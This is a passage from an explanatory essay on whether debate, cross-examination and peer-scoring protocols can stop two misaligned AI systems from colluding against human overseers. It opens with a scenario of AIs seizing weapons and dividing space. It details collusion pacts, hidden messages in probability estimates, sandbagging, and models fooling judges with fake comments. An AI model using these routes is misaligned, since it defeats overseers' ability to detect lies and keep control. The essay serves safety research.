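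Agent-4 and its ally, by then renamed Deep-2, gain access to weapons in several countries and push governments towards war. They estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and waiting would lower it further because Elara-3 is improving faster. They therefore contact Elara-3 and offer to settle. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. A new system called Consensus-1, a joint successor like the one described earlier, enforces the deal.

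Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a one-in-ten chance of winning but end up with three quarters of space, because they can do enormous harm even when they can't win, and they care much less about avoiding that harm than Elara-3 and the humans do. A draw in the contest model gives A and B nothing, but in practice a system that can ruin a draw for everyone else may be able to get concessions in return for holding back.

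The scenario's author thinks each misaligned system would prefer to cooperate while that helped, then betray its partner as soon as it could take power alone. The alliance lasts because neither system ever becomes able to do so. The author also considers a collapse into world war plausible, and chose to end the scenario with a deal partly because that was easier to work out. Another member of the project found the course of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic".

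Humans in the story avoid the war and keep the Earth. But most world leaders don't know about the division of space, and most of the world's AI chips run Consensus-1, which the AI systems designed. That comes close to a joint takeover, even though neither rival defeated the other or the humans.

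## Does debate keep two dishonest systems honest?

H would much rather have A and B compete with arguments for a prize that H awards than fight with computers and weapons. Debate, a training method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the best-known attempt to set up such a contest.

A round begins with a question from H. A and B each choose an answer, which may be the same, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true things. That system wins, the other loses, and training reinforces what the winner did. After training, H can skip the arguments and use the answers alone, because the systems should have learned to give answers that would survive a debate.

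### From a large claim to one small step

Suppose H asks how many of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The right answer is 6, but A says 7. The judge doesn't want to check sixteen numbers, so A has to say how its total divides between the two halves of the range. B then picks the half whose count it thinks is wrong, and A has to divide that count in the same way.

| Range in dispute | A's claim | How A divides it | B challenges |
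|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 prime | 14 isn't prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and A loses. A could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but a false total always leaves at least one false half for B to find. Each challenge halves the range, so a million numbers need only about 20 challenges. The judge only has to add up A's figures and test one number. If A had said 6 and divided it truthfully, no challenge would have worked.

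Debates about everyday questions narrow in the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears the full case for either place. But if both systems are good at this, each raises its strongest point, so the one line of argument the judge hears is evidence about all the arguments they could have made. If the first system switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, it should lose, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska.

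### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the question gets longer. A polynomial-time judge always finishes in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Polynomial time is a rough definition of what a computer can manage in practice.

Call the judge J and the question q. If a single system offers some evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that makes J say yes?" In a debate with two turns, A offers x, B replies with y, and A can be sure of winning only if some x survives every possible reply:

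∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = yes

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the best play by both sides lets J decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and simulating a deterministic physical process for exponentially many steps.

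Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since real judges are people and real systems don't play perfectly. The result depends on several assumptions:

- whatever one side gains, the other loses;
- both sides play as well as possible;
- the judge can check the last step;
- the debaters care about winning and nothing else.

None of these assumptions requires an honest debater. In the example with the primes, B could be just as dishonest as A. B attacks the false total because B wants to win, and if A expects that, A does better to say 6. Debate therefore appeals to an H that trusts neither system. But all of these assumptions can fail when both debaters want to take over.

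### A lie that both of them want

Suppose H asks whether it is safe to install an update to the software that confines A and B. The update has a hidden flaw that would let both of them out, and A says it is safe. If B agrees, the judge has nothing to choose between them, so each has an even chance of winning. If B reveals the flaw, B wins with probability j, the judge's accuracy. Exposing the lie is therefore worth j − ½ of a win to B. Let L be the value to B of the lie succeeding, also measured in wins. B keeps quiet if

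L > j − ½

With a perfect judge, B gains from lying only if the lie is worth more than half a win to it. That might be enough to keep B honest about prime numbers or holidays. But if B values its share of a takeover at 1,000 wins, it gains from any lie that raises its chance of getting that share by more than 1 in 2,000. Debate could therefore work on thousands of ordinary questions and fail on the few that decide who is in control, and H would get no warning from the good record on the ordinary ones.

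The scoring is still zero-sum here, but the game isn't, because A and B both value something that H doesn't score. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original proposal mentions the zero-sum property only briefly and doesn't analyse the game.

H can also spoil the property through the scoring. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes an "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me" pact. It can arise if both systems earn points when both answers look good, or if both lose points when a debate ends without a clear result. Either rule might seem fair to a debate's designer. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both sides for honesty and saw the same danger, because H has no independent test of honesty and two systems telling consistent lies would earn the reward.

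*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) recommends cooperative debate, in which each debater supplies evidence the other missed, because competing debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Cooperation may well be better for systems that are trying to find the right answer, but it would give a dishonest system less reason to expose its rival.

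Strict zero-sum scoring protects H against one route to collusion, trading favours over many rounds. If B lets A win today, A can repay B only by losing another day, which leaves both where they started. Irving and colleagues note that remembering past debates therefore doesn't change the best way to play. But this protection disappears once A and B care about more than their scores.

H could give B a stronger incentive to expose A's lies by assigning the sides, so that B always has to argue against A's answer. B then gives up an expected j wins by throwing the debate, instead of the j − ½ it would give up by agreeing. But the judge may be unable to tell a deliberately weak objection to a lie from an honest objection to the truth.

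### Can training break the pact?

Christiano's argument about overlooked thefts also applies here. Training should favour a version of B that exposes the lie, because exposing it scores higher than staying silent. But the pressure from training may be weaker than whatever holds the pact together.

The closest thing to a test so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge gives the rewards.) The judge was a weaker Gemini model. In one version, the researchers instructed the solver to give a wrong answer and the critic to persuade the judge to reach the wrong verdict, so the critic had to defend any wrong answer.

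Those instructions amount to a pact, and training mostly broke it. The solver learned to ignore its instructions and solve the problems, and its best accuracy roughly matched that of a solver with normal instructions. The critic improved less and kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge continued to believe.

In other runs, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but it lost points for conceding and rarely conceded by the end. This is encouraging for H in one respect, because a critic that won't concede can't easily keep quiet about a lie.

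Kenton and colleagues call the misleading instructions a relatively mild stress test. The model had nothing to gain from deceiving the judge, whereas A and B would benefit from it. They might also understand that they were being trained and try to preserve their pact.

Training can reinforce a betrayal only if one happens. Suppose B accidentally breaks the pact once in every 10,000 debates where the pact matters. Over 100,000 such debates, B will break it about ten times, win each time, and become more likely to do it again. But if B breaks it only once in every 100 million, the chance of any betrayal in those 100,000 debates is about 0.1%.

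In exploration hacking, a model influences its own training by avoiding certain actions. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) created models to do this in *Exploration Hacking*. The models resisted training meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks, but still performed well on related tasks. Jang and colleagues also found that leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they know enough about how they are being trained.

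So a single system can probably hold back if it has learned to. A pact is harder to preserve, because a slip by either side can break it and both have to recognise which questions it covers. H can also look for signs of a pact. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest letting a trusted model make many attempts at the same task, to estimate how much reward the debaters are leaving unclaimed. If a weaker model finds a serious flaw even once in a hundred tries, and B never mentions it, H has good reason to suspect B.

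Most debate proposals use two copies of one model, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. But copies presumably share their goals, so a lie that helps one also helps the other. Ideally, H would have two systems that are equally skilled but have different goals, though it can measure skill much more easily than goals.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

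B may want to win, know that A is lying, and still be unable to show it.

Kovařík and Carey studied this question in a simple model where debaters reveal one fact per turn to a judge who will hear only a limited number. If each side can reveal N facts and the answer depends on no more than N, the judge reaches the correct answer, because either side can reveal everything that matters. If it depends on even one more, the judge can end up completely wrong. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold. A debater defending it has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

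A dishonest debater can also stall by raising unlikely problems that each take a turn to answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest that the judge reverse the speaking order as a check. If that changes the result much, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

A more serious problem arises when A uses an argument whose flaw nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an enormous number that is the product of two large primes. A claims that the number is prime. To support the claim, A splits the possible factors into several ranges and says that none contains a factor. B knows this is false, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. But finding a factor would take far too long, so B can't tell which range to challenge. B has to guess, then guess again each time A splits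 the chosen range into smaller ones.

A can make such an argument without knowing where the flaw is and without B's cooperation. A doesn't need to be cunning either. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that these arguments emerged naturally in experiments with people.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, in which B no longer has to find the flaw. A is the prover and B is the estimator:

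1. A answers the question, and B estimates how likely each possible answer is. A earns some points if B considers A's answer likely.
2. A breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and B gives a probability that each is true.
3. A picks a subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a human can check.

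In each round, A gains points by correctly saying whether B's estimate is too high or too low, in proportion to the size of the error, and B loses the same number. Suppose A offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. B can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one A picks is probably true, so B is off by only ten percentage points. If A uses the same trick again, B is off by about one percentage point, so A gains almost nothing from it.

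Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. An A that answers honestly, and can support its answers with suitable arguments, can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever B does. Here d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how fragile it is. An A that gets only a share c of the questions right can expect at most

c/ρ^(d+1) + η

against a B that plays well. The margin η is one that B can shrink by doing more computing. If η is small enough, A does best by being right. B needs more computing power than A, but not an impossible amount.

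The main condition is that the argument must not be too fragile. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof in which each of 1,000 steps is essential has a ρ of 1,000. If A has only fragile arguments, the game rejects A's claim even when it is true. This makes the game less useful, but it is a safer error than accepting a false claim.

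The guarantee also has practical limits. With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5, the guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/4,096 of a point, so B has to make η smaller than that for the guarantee to be useful. B's computing needs grow with 1/η², and exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step. The theory is also new, and the July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a mistaken definition of fragility.

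This removes one of A's best ways to lie to a B that wants to win. It doesn't stop a B that wants the lie to succeed, because B could call A's false answer likely and accept the loss of points.

### Do debates help real judges?

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had an honest program and a lying program reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that couldn't see the image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels the debaters chose.

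Later results depended heavily on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not read the text under discussion. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found small benefits or none when a weaker AI judge could see everything the debaters could. H's situation is closer to the second, because H can usually read A's plan but can't tell whether it's a good one.

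In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In some runs, the solver just defended its own work, which researchers call consultancy. In others, a critic also said whether it agreed. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference for the other two pairs.

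The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it. This matters a great deal for H, because B's motives are less important if the judge checks what B says, but B must be honest if the judge takes its word. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

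In these tests, a single round of criticism also worked about as well as a longer exchange. H could therefore have B examine A's plan just once, avoiding a long conversation in which the two might learn about each other.

Human judges have done somewhat better than weaker AI judges in recent work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. The share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser arguing for one statement, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

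Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could have been due to chance.

An improvement of 16 points is substantial, but a judge who is right 57.6% of the time isn't much better than a coin flip. If j is 0.576 in the condition for silence, B gains only 0.076 of a win by exposing A. When B values its share of a takeover at 1,000 wins, it would then keep quiet if the lie raised its chance of getting that share by 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 2,000 under a perfect judge. Poor judging therefore lets more lies through and also makes collusion more attractive.

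H could do better with several judges. When Carro and colleagues combined human votes with different weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more AI judges gave no significant improvement. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer was more likely to give in than a minority with the wrong one.

Skilled liars may also exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 points, and the study used only manipulations that had changed at least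 one AI model's verdict. Still, if a liar could take 8.6 points from a judge who starts at 57.6%, B would have no reason to expose the lie.

Training against a judge gives systems a lot of practice at finding such weaknesses. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a solver trained without a critic soon learned to fool the judge. For example, it inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by the time training was 60% complete, almost every solution contained them. Its accuracy reached 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key.

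That result depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length impressed the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, such as made-up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, but the solver began using capital letters and accusations. So debate kept the answers fairly honest, but not the arguments. For H, the answers matter more, but the bluffing shows that the systems were learning to deceive whenever the judge wouldn't catch them.

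### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for the UK AI Security Institute about an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Their sketch is a good test of how far debate can take H, because a safety case has to state every assumption.

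The argument has four premises: training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, a system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, this share stays small when the system is in use, and the company can tolerate those errors.

Each claim needs support that nobody can fully provide yet. The first needs evidence that the debaters didn't hold back in training, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't know how to get it. The second needs a debate game that defeats tangled arguments, for which they rely on the prover-estimator game. It also needs human judges without large systematic errors, because random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training but a bias that A can predict won't.

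People couldn't judge every debate, so in practice an AI model would imitate the human judges. Buhl and colleagues warn that this model might deliberately misrepresent what people think, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. H would then have to distrust this model as well as the two debaters.

Debates and training would continue after deployment to keep the error rate low. The research system would work in a data centre without outside connections for perhaps twelve hours at a time, with a complete reset after each session. A version of the same model would check each finished paper through repeated debates, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every one.

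The last claim, that the company can tolerate the remaining errors, is the hardest to apply to A and B. Suppose that debate limits bad actions to 0.1% of the total, and that A takes 10,000 actions in one run. A could then take ten bad actions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which A chooses them to do as much harm as possible. The company is safe if successful sabotage would take a hundred bad actions, but not if it would take five. Its safety also depends on bad actions from separate runs not adding up to successful sabotage, and Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

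They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and that its tolerance for errors probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems. They hope it might apply to early, tightly confined systems that help with safety research. A takeover attempt may need only one approved action, such as installing the faulty update, and A and B also have the most to gain by agreeing on that kind of action.

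## What does cross-examination add?

A debater with a false claim can sometimes avoid refutation by being vague. Suppose A says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. A counts three primes between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). If B objects that A has counted 5 twice, A replies that the second range starts just after 5. If B then points out that this range contains only one prime, A goes back to including 5. A judge could sort this out in a minute, but in a dispute about the software that confines A and B, the ambiguous term might take pages to define, and the judge reads only a few lines.

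Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people about physics puzzles. In 2020 they proposed cross-examination as a remedy.

### Questioning a copy

H can copy A as it was before B attacked anything. B then asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument B will attack, so it can't choose its answer to protect that part. If it says yes, B attacks the addition, and if it says no, B attacks the count for the second range. If several copies disagree, B shows the judge their conflicting answers. A therefore has to settle what its terms mean when it makes the argument, and it can't move the mistake to another step later.

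Cross-examination is easy with a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that H can run the model again with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its input. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class of problems called NEXP, in which the proof that an answer is right may be exponentially long. Nobody could write out or read such a proof, but A has to answer questions about any line of it as though it existed. Questioning isolated copies of A makes it hard for A to invent the lines as needed.

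A might still avoid answering, for instance by having every copy reply that the question is badly framed. Barnes and Christiano hoped this would backfire, because B could quote the evasion as soon as A relied on the point.

The method does much less against collusion. Barnes and Christiano told their judges to assume that at least one debater was honest, so any claim that neither side disputed counted as true. That rule is reasonable if the debaters only want to win, since a liar would expect to lose to an honest opponent. But if A and B both want the faulty update installed, B won't ask A's copy any question that might expose the fault.

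H could ask the questions instead, because the version of cross-examination in the 2023 paper lets the judge question copies of A too. This would expose A if it makes up its story as it goes along. But if A has prepared one consistent false story, all the copies will tell it, and H has to find the flaw without B's help.

### Checking one step out of thousands

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built cross-examination into a protocol for long tasks that depend on human judgement, such as drafting a contract. They call it doubly efficient because an honest debater needs little more computing than the task itself, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task. It works like this:

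1. At each step that needs a judgement, A states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. A and B jointly draw a random number, which turns A's probability into a yes or a no, and the task continues from there.
3. B accepts the step or challenges it.
4. If B challenges, the judge puts that one step to people many times. A wins if the share who say yes is close enough to A's probability, and otherwise B wins.
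5. If B never challenges, A's final answer stands.

In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn. A searches the literature, leaves out one study as clearly flawed, and puts the probability that a person would agree at 3/4. B challenges that decision. Human raters then look at this one study, without having to reread the rest of the review, and A wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

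The random draw also uses cross-examination. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is truly random, so is the result, and A can't steer the task towards a convenient outcome. But two colluding systems could agree on both numbers beforehand.

An honest A wins with a true claim at least 60% of the time, whatever B does, and A wins with a false claim at most 40% of the time if B is honest. That gap is small, but H can repeat the debate, and the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

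As in the later prover-estimator game, the guarantee holds only if small errors in the individual judgements can't add up to a large change in the final answer. K measures how much they can add up, and the judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K². Even at K = 1, the constants in the proof come to about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. So the theorem shows how the number of judgements grows with K, but it isn't a practical estimate of how many are needed.

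The guarantee about dishonest systems is also limited. An honest debater can beat any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power, but the theorem guarantees nothing if both debaters abandon the honest strategy. Humans also make judgements only during training. Once the system is in use, H trusts A's output unless B objects, so B only has to stay silent to keep a pact with A.

### Partners who can't talk

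Cross-examination combines two older ideas from complexity theory, multi-prover proofs and refereed games. Chen, McCauley and Singh divide most existing games between a checker and several powerful provers into those based on cooperation and those based on conflict. The provers in a multi-prover proof work as a team but can't communicate during questioning, while those in a refereed game compete.

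H can catch A and B even if they work as a team. Suppose they claim that three colours are enough to colour a certain map with 100 borders so that no two neighbouring regions match, when the map needs four. H separates them, picks a border at random, and asks A for the colour on one side and B for the colour on the other. Any shared colouring they prepare has at least one border with the same colour on both sides, so H catches them on at least one question in 100 on average. After 500 questions, the chance that they have escaped is below 1%. Using two different colourings doesn't help them, because H sometimes asks both about the same region.

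Cross-examination works against collusion by keeping A and B from communicating during questioning. They can share every goal and agree on their story in advance, but they can't adjust it once the questions start. Ordinary debate instead depends on A and B wanting opposite results, so each may hear everything the other says.

If H suspects that A and B both want the same lie to succeed, isolating them looks like the better protection. Isolation is also at least as powerful in theory, because isolated partners can prove any correct answer in NEXP, while open debate reaches only PSPACE. But the map question has exact rules that force the answers to fit together, which a question like "would people who understood this update approve of it?" lacks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about checking a powerful prover fail in general when the task depends on a black box such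 as human judgement, and they introduced competition to get around this.

H might also manage without B. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They prove that a single untrusted system can convince a checker even when the task depends on human judgement, provided the result would stay the same if a small share of the judgements were wrong. The checker can then sample the judgements instead of reviewing them all.

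Suppose a result rests on 10,000 judgements and could change only if at least 5% of them were wrong. If A had falsified 5% of them, checking 90 at random would find an error with 99% probability. (The full method also makes A prove that it asked the right questions.) But if a single false judgement is enough to change the result, the same 90 checks would find it less than 1% of the time. Earlier work that the three cite shows that no single-prover method can cover every such case.

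The faulty update is fragile in this way because one bad line in 10,000 could let both systems out. So H would still need B to point to that line.

### Honest arguments with a second purpose

A debater can also serve a hidden aim without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one debater proves it. But that debater has many good arguments to choose from, and picks the ones that suggest neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that maintenance was neglected, which nobody had asked about or checked.

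They illustrate the general point with a search task. A program has to return any marked entry from a long list. If some hidden fact is true, three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half, and if it's false, only a quarter are. Every entry the program returns is a correct answer, and the search takes equally long on average in both cases. Yet anyone who gave the fact a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 75% after seeing an entry from the second half.

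Holland and colleagues then calculate how far the doubly-efficient protocol allows this. In their analysis, A estimates each probability honestly, then shifts the estimate slightly up or down depending on the hidden message. If the shift is less than a quarter of the error that the judge tolerates, A's chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. A larger shift carries more information but makes a successful challenge more likely.

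Small shifts add up over many steps. One toss of a slightly loaded coin reveals almost nothing, but thousands show which way it leans. In the protocol, the information sent grows at least in proportion to the square of the shift times the number of steps, until the whole message has been sent. If A halves the shift to be safer, it can make up for it with a debate four times as long.

This avoids a weakness of relying on rivalry, which is that B may be eager to win and still have nothing to attack. If A uses a true argument about a software fault to nudge H towards giving AI systems more access, B can't win by calling the argument false, and may well welcome the nudge too. The shifts could also carry messages between A and B. Holland and colleagues measure what reaches the judge, but B receives A's probabilities directly and could read a code in them.

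The proposed remedy lets B challenge a pattern as well as a single step. B adds up A's errors over a window of recent steps and objects if they lean persistently in one direction. Honest errors mostly cancel out over a long window, but a constant shift accumulates. Under this rule, an honest A wins a true claim at least 3/5 of the time, while an A whose shift is large enough to detect over the window wins at most one time in 150.

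The smallest detectable shift shrinks with the square root of the window's length. By the paper's formulas, the window must be 256 steps long for the guarantee to cover the shifts that were safe for A under the old rules, and 25,600 steps long to cover shifts a tenth as large. The judge has to audit the whole window, so stronger protection requires more human judgement, although the work A and B do at each step stays the same.

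Holland and colleagues present this only as a defence against the strategy they studied. A could get around it by shifting up on one step and down on the next in a pattern that B knows, so that the errors cancel over the window. A simpler problem is that B has to raise the challenge, and it won't do so if it has joined the plot.

### Scoring one report against another

So far, H has needed at least an occasional human judgement to settle a dispute. Economists have a method for cases where H can't check the answer at all. If two systems know related things, A's report should help predict B's, so H can score each report against the other.

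Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) give a small example in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a theory of how to set rewards for AI systems whose goals and abilities are unknown. In the version used here, the update is safe half the time. If it's safe, A and B each privately receive a high signal. If it isn't, one of them, chosen at random, receives a low signal and the other a high one. H wants both systems to approve the update only if it's safe, but both systems always prefer to approve.

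A system with a low signal knows that the update is unsafe and that the other system has a high signal. A system with a high signal should believe there is a 2/3 probability that the other also has a high signal. H knows this too, and scores A's report by how well the beliefs matching that report predict B's report. H doubles the probability those beliefs gave to B's actual report, then subtracts the sum of the squares of the probabilities they gave to each possible report. If both report high, for example, A gets 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9.

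| A's score | B reports high | B reports low |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports high** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **A reports low** | 1 | −1 |

Suppose B is truthful. If A has a high signal, it earns 5/9 on average by telling the truth and 1/3 by lying. If A has a low signal, it earns 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. Either way, A earns 2/9 more by telling the truth, and the same holds for B. H also adds a payment that cancels each system's preference for approving, and an unlimited penalty for acting against instructions. A and B then do exactly what H wants, even though H learns about the update only from them.

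Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any number of signals, as long as different signals lead to different beliefs about the other system and H can make the rewards large enough. They call it a benchmark because H has to know precisely what each system would believe in each case. They also assume that H can give unlimited rewards without losing anything.

### A pact against the score

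That proof covers the case where one system lies and the other tells the truth. The paper doesn't work through a pact between them in this example, but the score table makes that easy to do.

Suppose A and B agree to always report high. Each then scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. H approves every update and gets the wrong result whenever the update is unsafe, which is half the time. So the scoring rule slightly rewards A and B for deceiving H together.

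The pact is unstable, though. If B keeps to it, A scores 1 by reporting low and only 7/9 by reporting high. A therefore gains 2/9 by breaking the pact, which is as large as the earlier reward for honesty. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and A and B go back to reporting honestly if they can't trust each other.

It therefore has the same weakness as the prisoner's dilemma when A and B meet repeatedly. If a betrayal leads to honest reporting from then on, the pact holds when the chance of another round is at least

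(1 − 7/9)/(1 − 2/3) = 2/3

B would notice a betrayal at once, because A's low report changes what H tells B to do. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change this threshold.

Larger scores do help against a different motive, the benefit that A and B expect from the unsafe update itself. H has to make 2/9 of a point worth more to B than that benefit, so one point must be worth more than 4.5 times as much to B as the update. H can easily do this if B merely likes approving things. If the update would let B take over, H would have to offer B several times the value of a takeover, which raises again the problem of what H can credibly promise.

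H could look for signs of the pact. Honest systems would produce a low report in half of all cases, so ten cases in a row without one would happen by chance only once in 1,024. But A and B could save their false reports for the few updates that matter and balance them with low reports about safe ones. Their scores and the frequency of low reports would then look normal. H could discover the deception only by independently checking whether some of the updates were safe, and peer scoring was supposed to make such checks unnecessary.

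Dishonest reporting can also be stable, even without a pact. If A always reports high and B always reports low, neither gains by changing alone. A scores 1/9 each time and B scores 1. H then blocks every update, which is safe but useless.

### Peer scoring with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer scoring on real models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They had another language model, the expert, make the predictions, so they didn't need to know what each model believed. The expert estimates how likely B's answer is, then estimates it again after reading A's answer. A's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If A's answer raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, A scores about 0.69, and if it lowers the estimate to 5%, A loses the same amount.

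The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, using no answer key and an expert with only 135 million parameters. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. Rewards from an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

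They suggest that a weak expert may work better because it has to rely on A, so a misleading answer from A makes its prediction of B's answer worse. A strong expert can work out the answer alone and learns little from A. In their tests, ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scoring still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

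The results on individual questions were uneven. Qiu and colleagues ran an honest and a deceptive version of the same model on questions from a set of 37,079. The honest version scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the models, where chance would give 50%. Average scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. H's questions about whether a plan is safe probably have a good deal in common with humanities questions.

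They acknowledge that their theorems, like the proof by Bergemann and colleagues, cover only a model that deceives alone. But the logarithmic score defeats the simple pact from the update example. If A always reports high, its report gives no information about B's, and an expert that has noticed this gives A a score of zero.

A slightly cleverer pact would do better. Suppose A and B both report high if the question has an even number of letters and low if it has an odd number. An expert that hasn't spotted the rule gives B's report a 50% chance before seeing A's and close to 100% afterwards. Each system then scores about 0.69, roughly eight times the 0.085 that honest reports would earn on average in the update example. A system that broke this pact alone would also lower its own score, so the scoring would give each a reason to keep to it. A and B wouldn't need to exchange messages after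 agreeing on the rule.

A stronger expert might notice the rule, predict B's report without A's help, and give both systems nothing. So using a weak expert, which helps against a single liar, could be a handicap against two. However, the models in the experiments wrote answers of several hundred words, and a pact would have to make all of that text predictable, not just one word.

Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four models in which one, two or three had instructions to deceive. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest models still scored better than two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. The deceivers had no pact and were following the same instructions to lie convincingly. If A and B are the only two systems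 and both are lying, H has no honest answer to compare theirs with.

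## When do opposite biases cancel out?

Two dishonest systems may still be useful to H if they want to mislead it in different directions. Economists have studied this possibility in "cheap talk" models of human experts, such as lobbyists advising a legislature. In these models, the experts know something the decision maker doesn't, they can say anything without penalty, and the decision maker can't check their claims. An expert's bias is the gap between the decision the expert wants and the one that is best for the decision maker.

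### Two experts and one number

Suppose H has to decide how many hours a week a research project may run unsupervised. A and B know the right answer is 10, but H doesn't.

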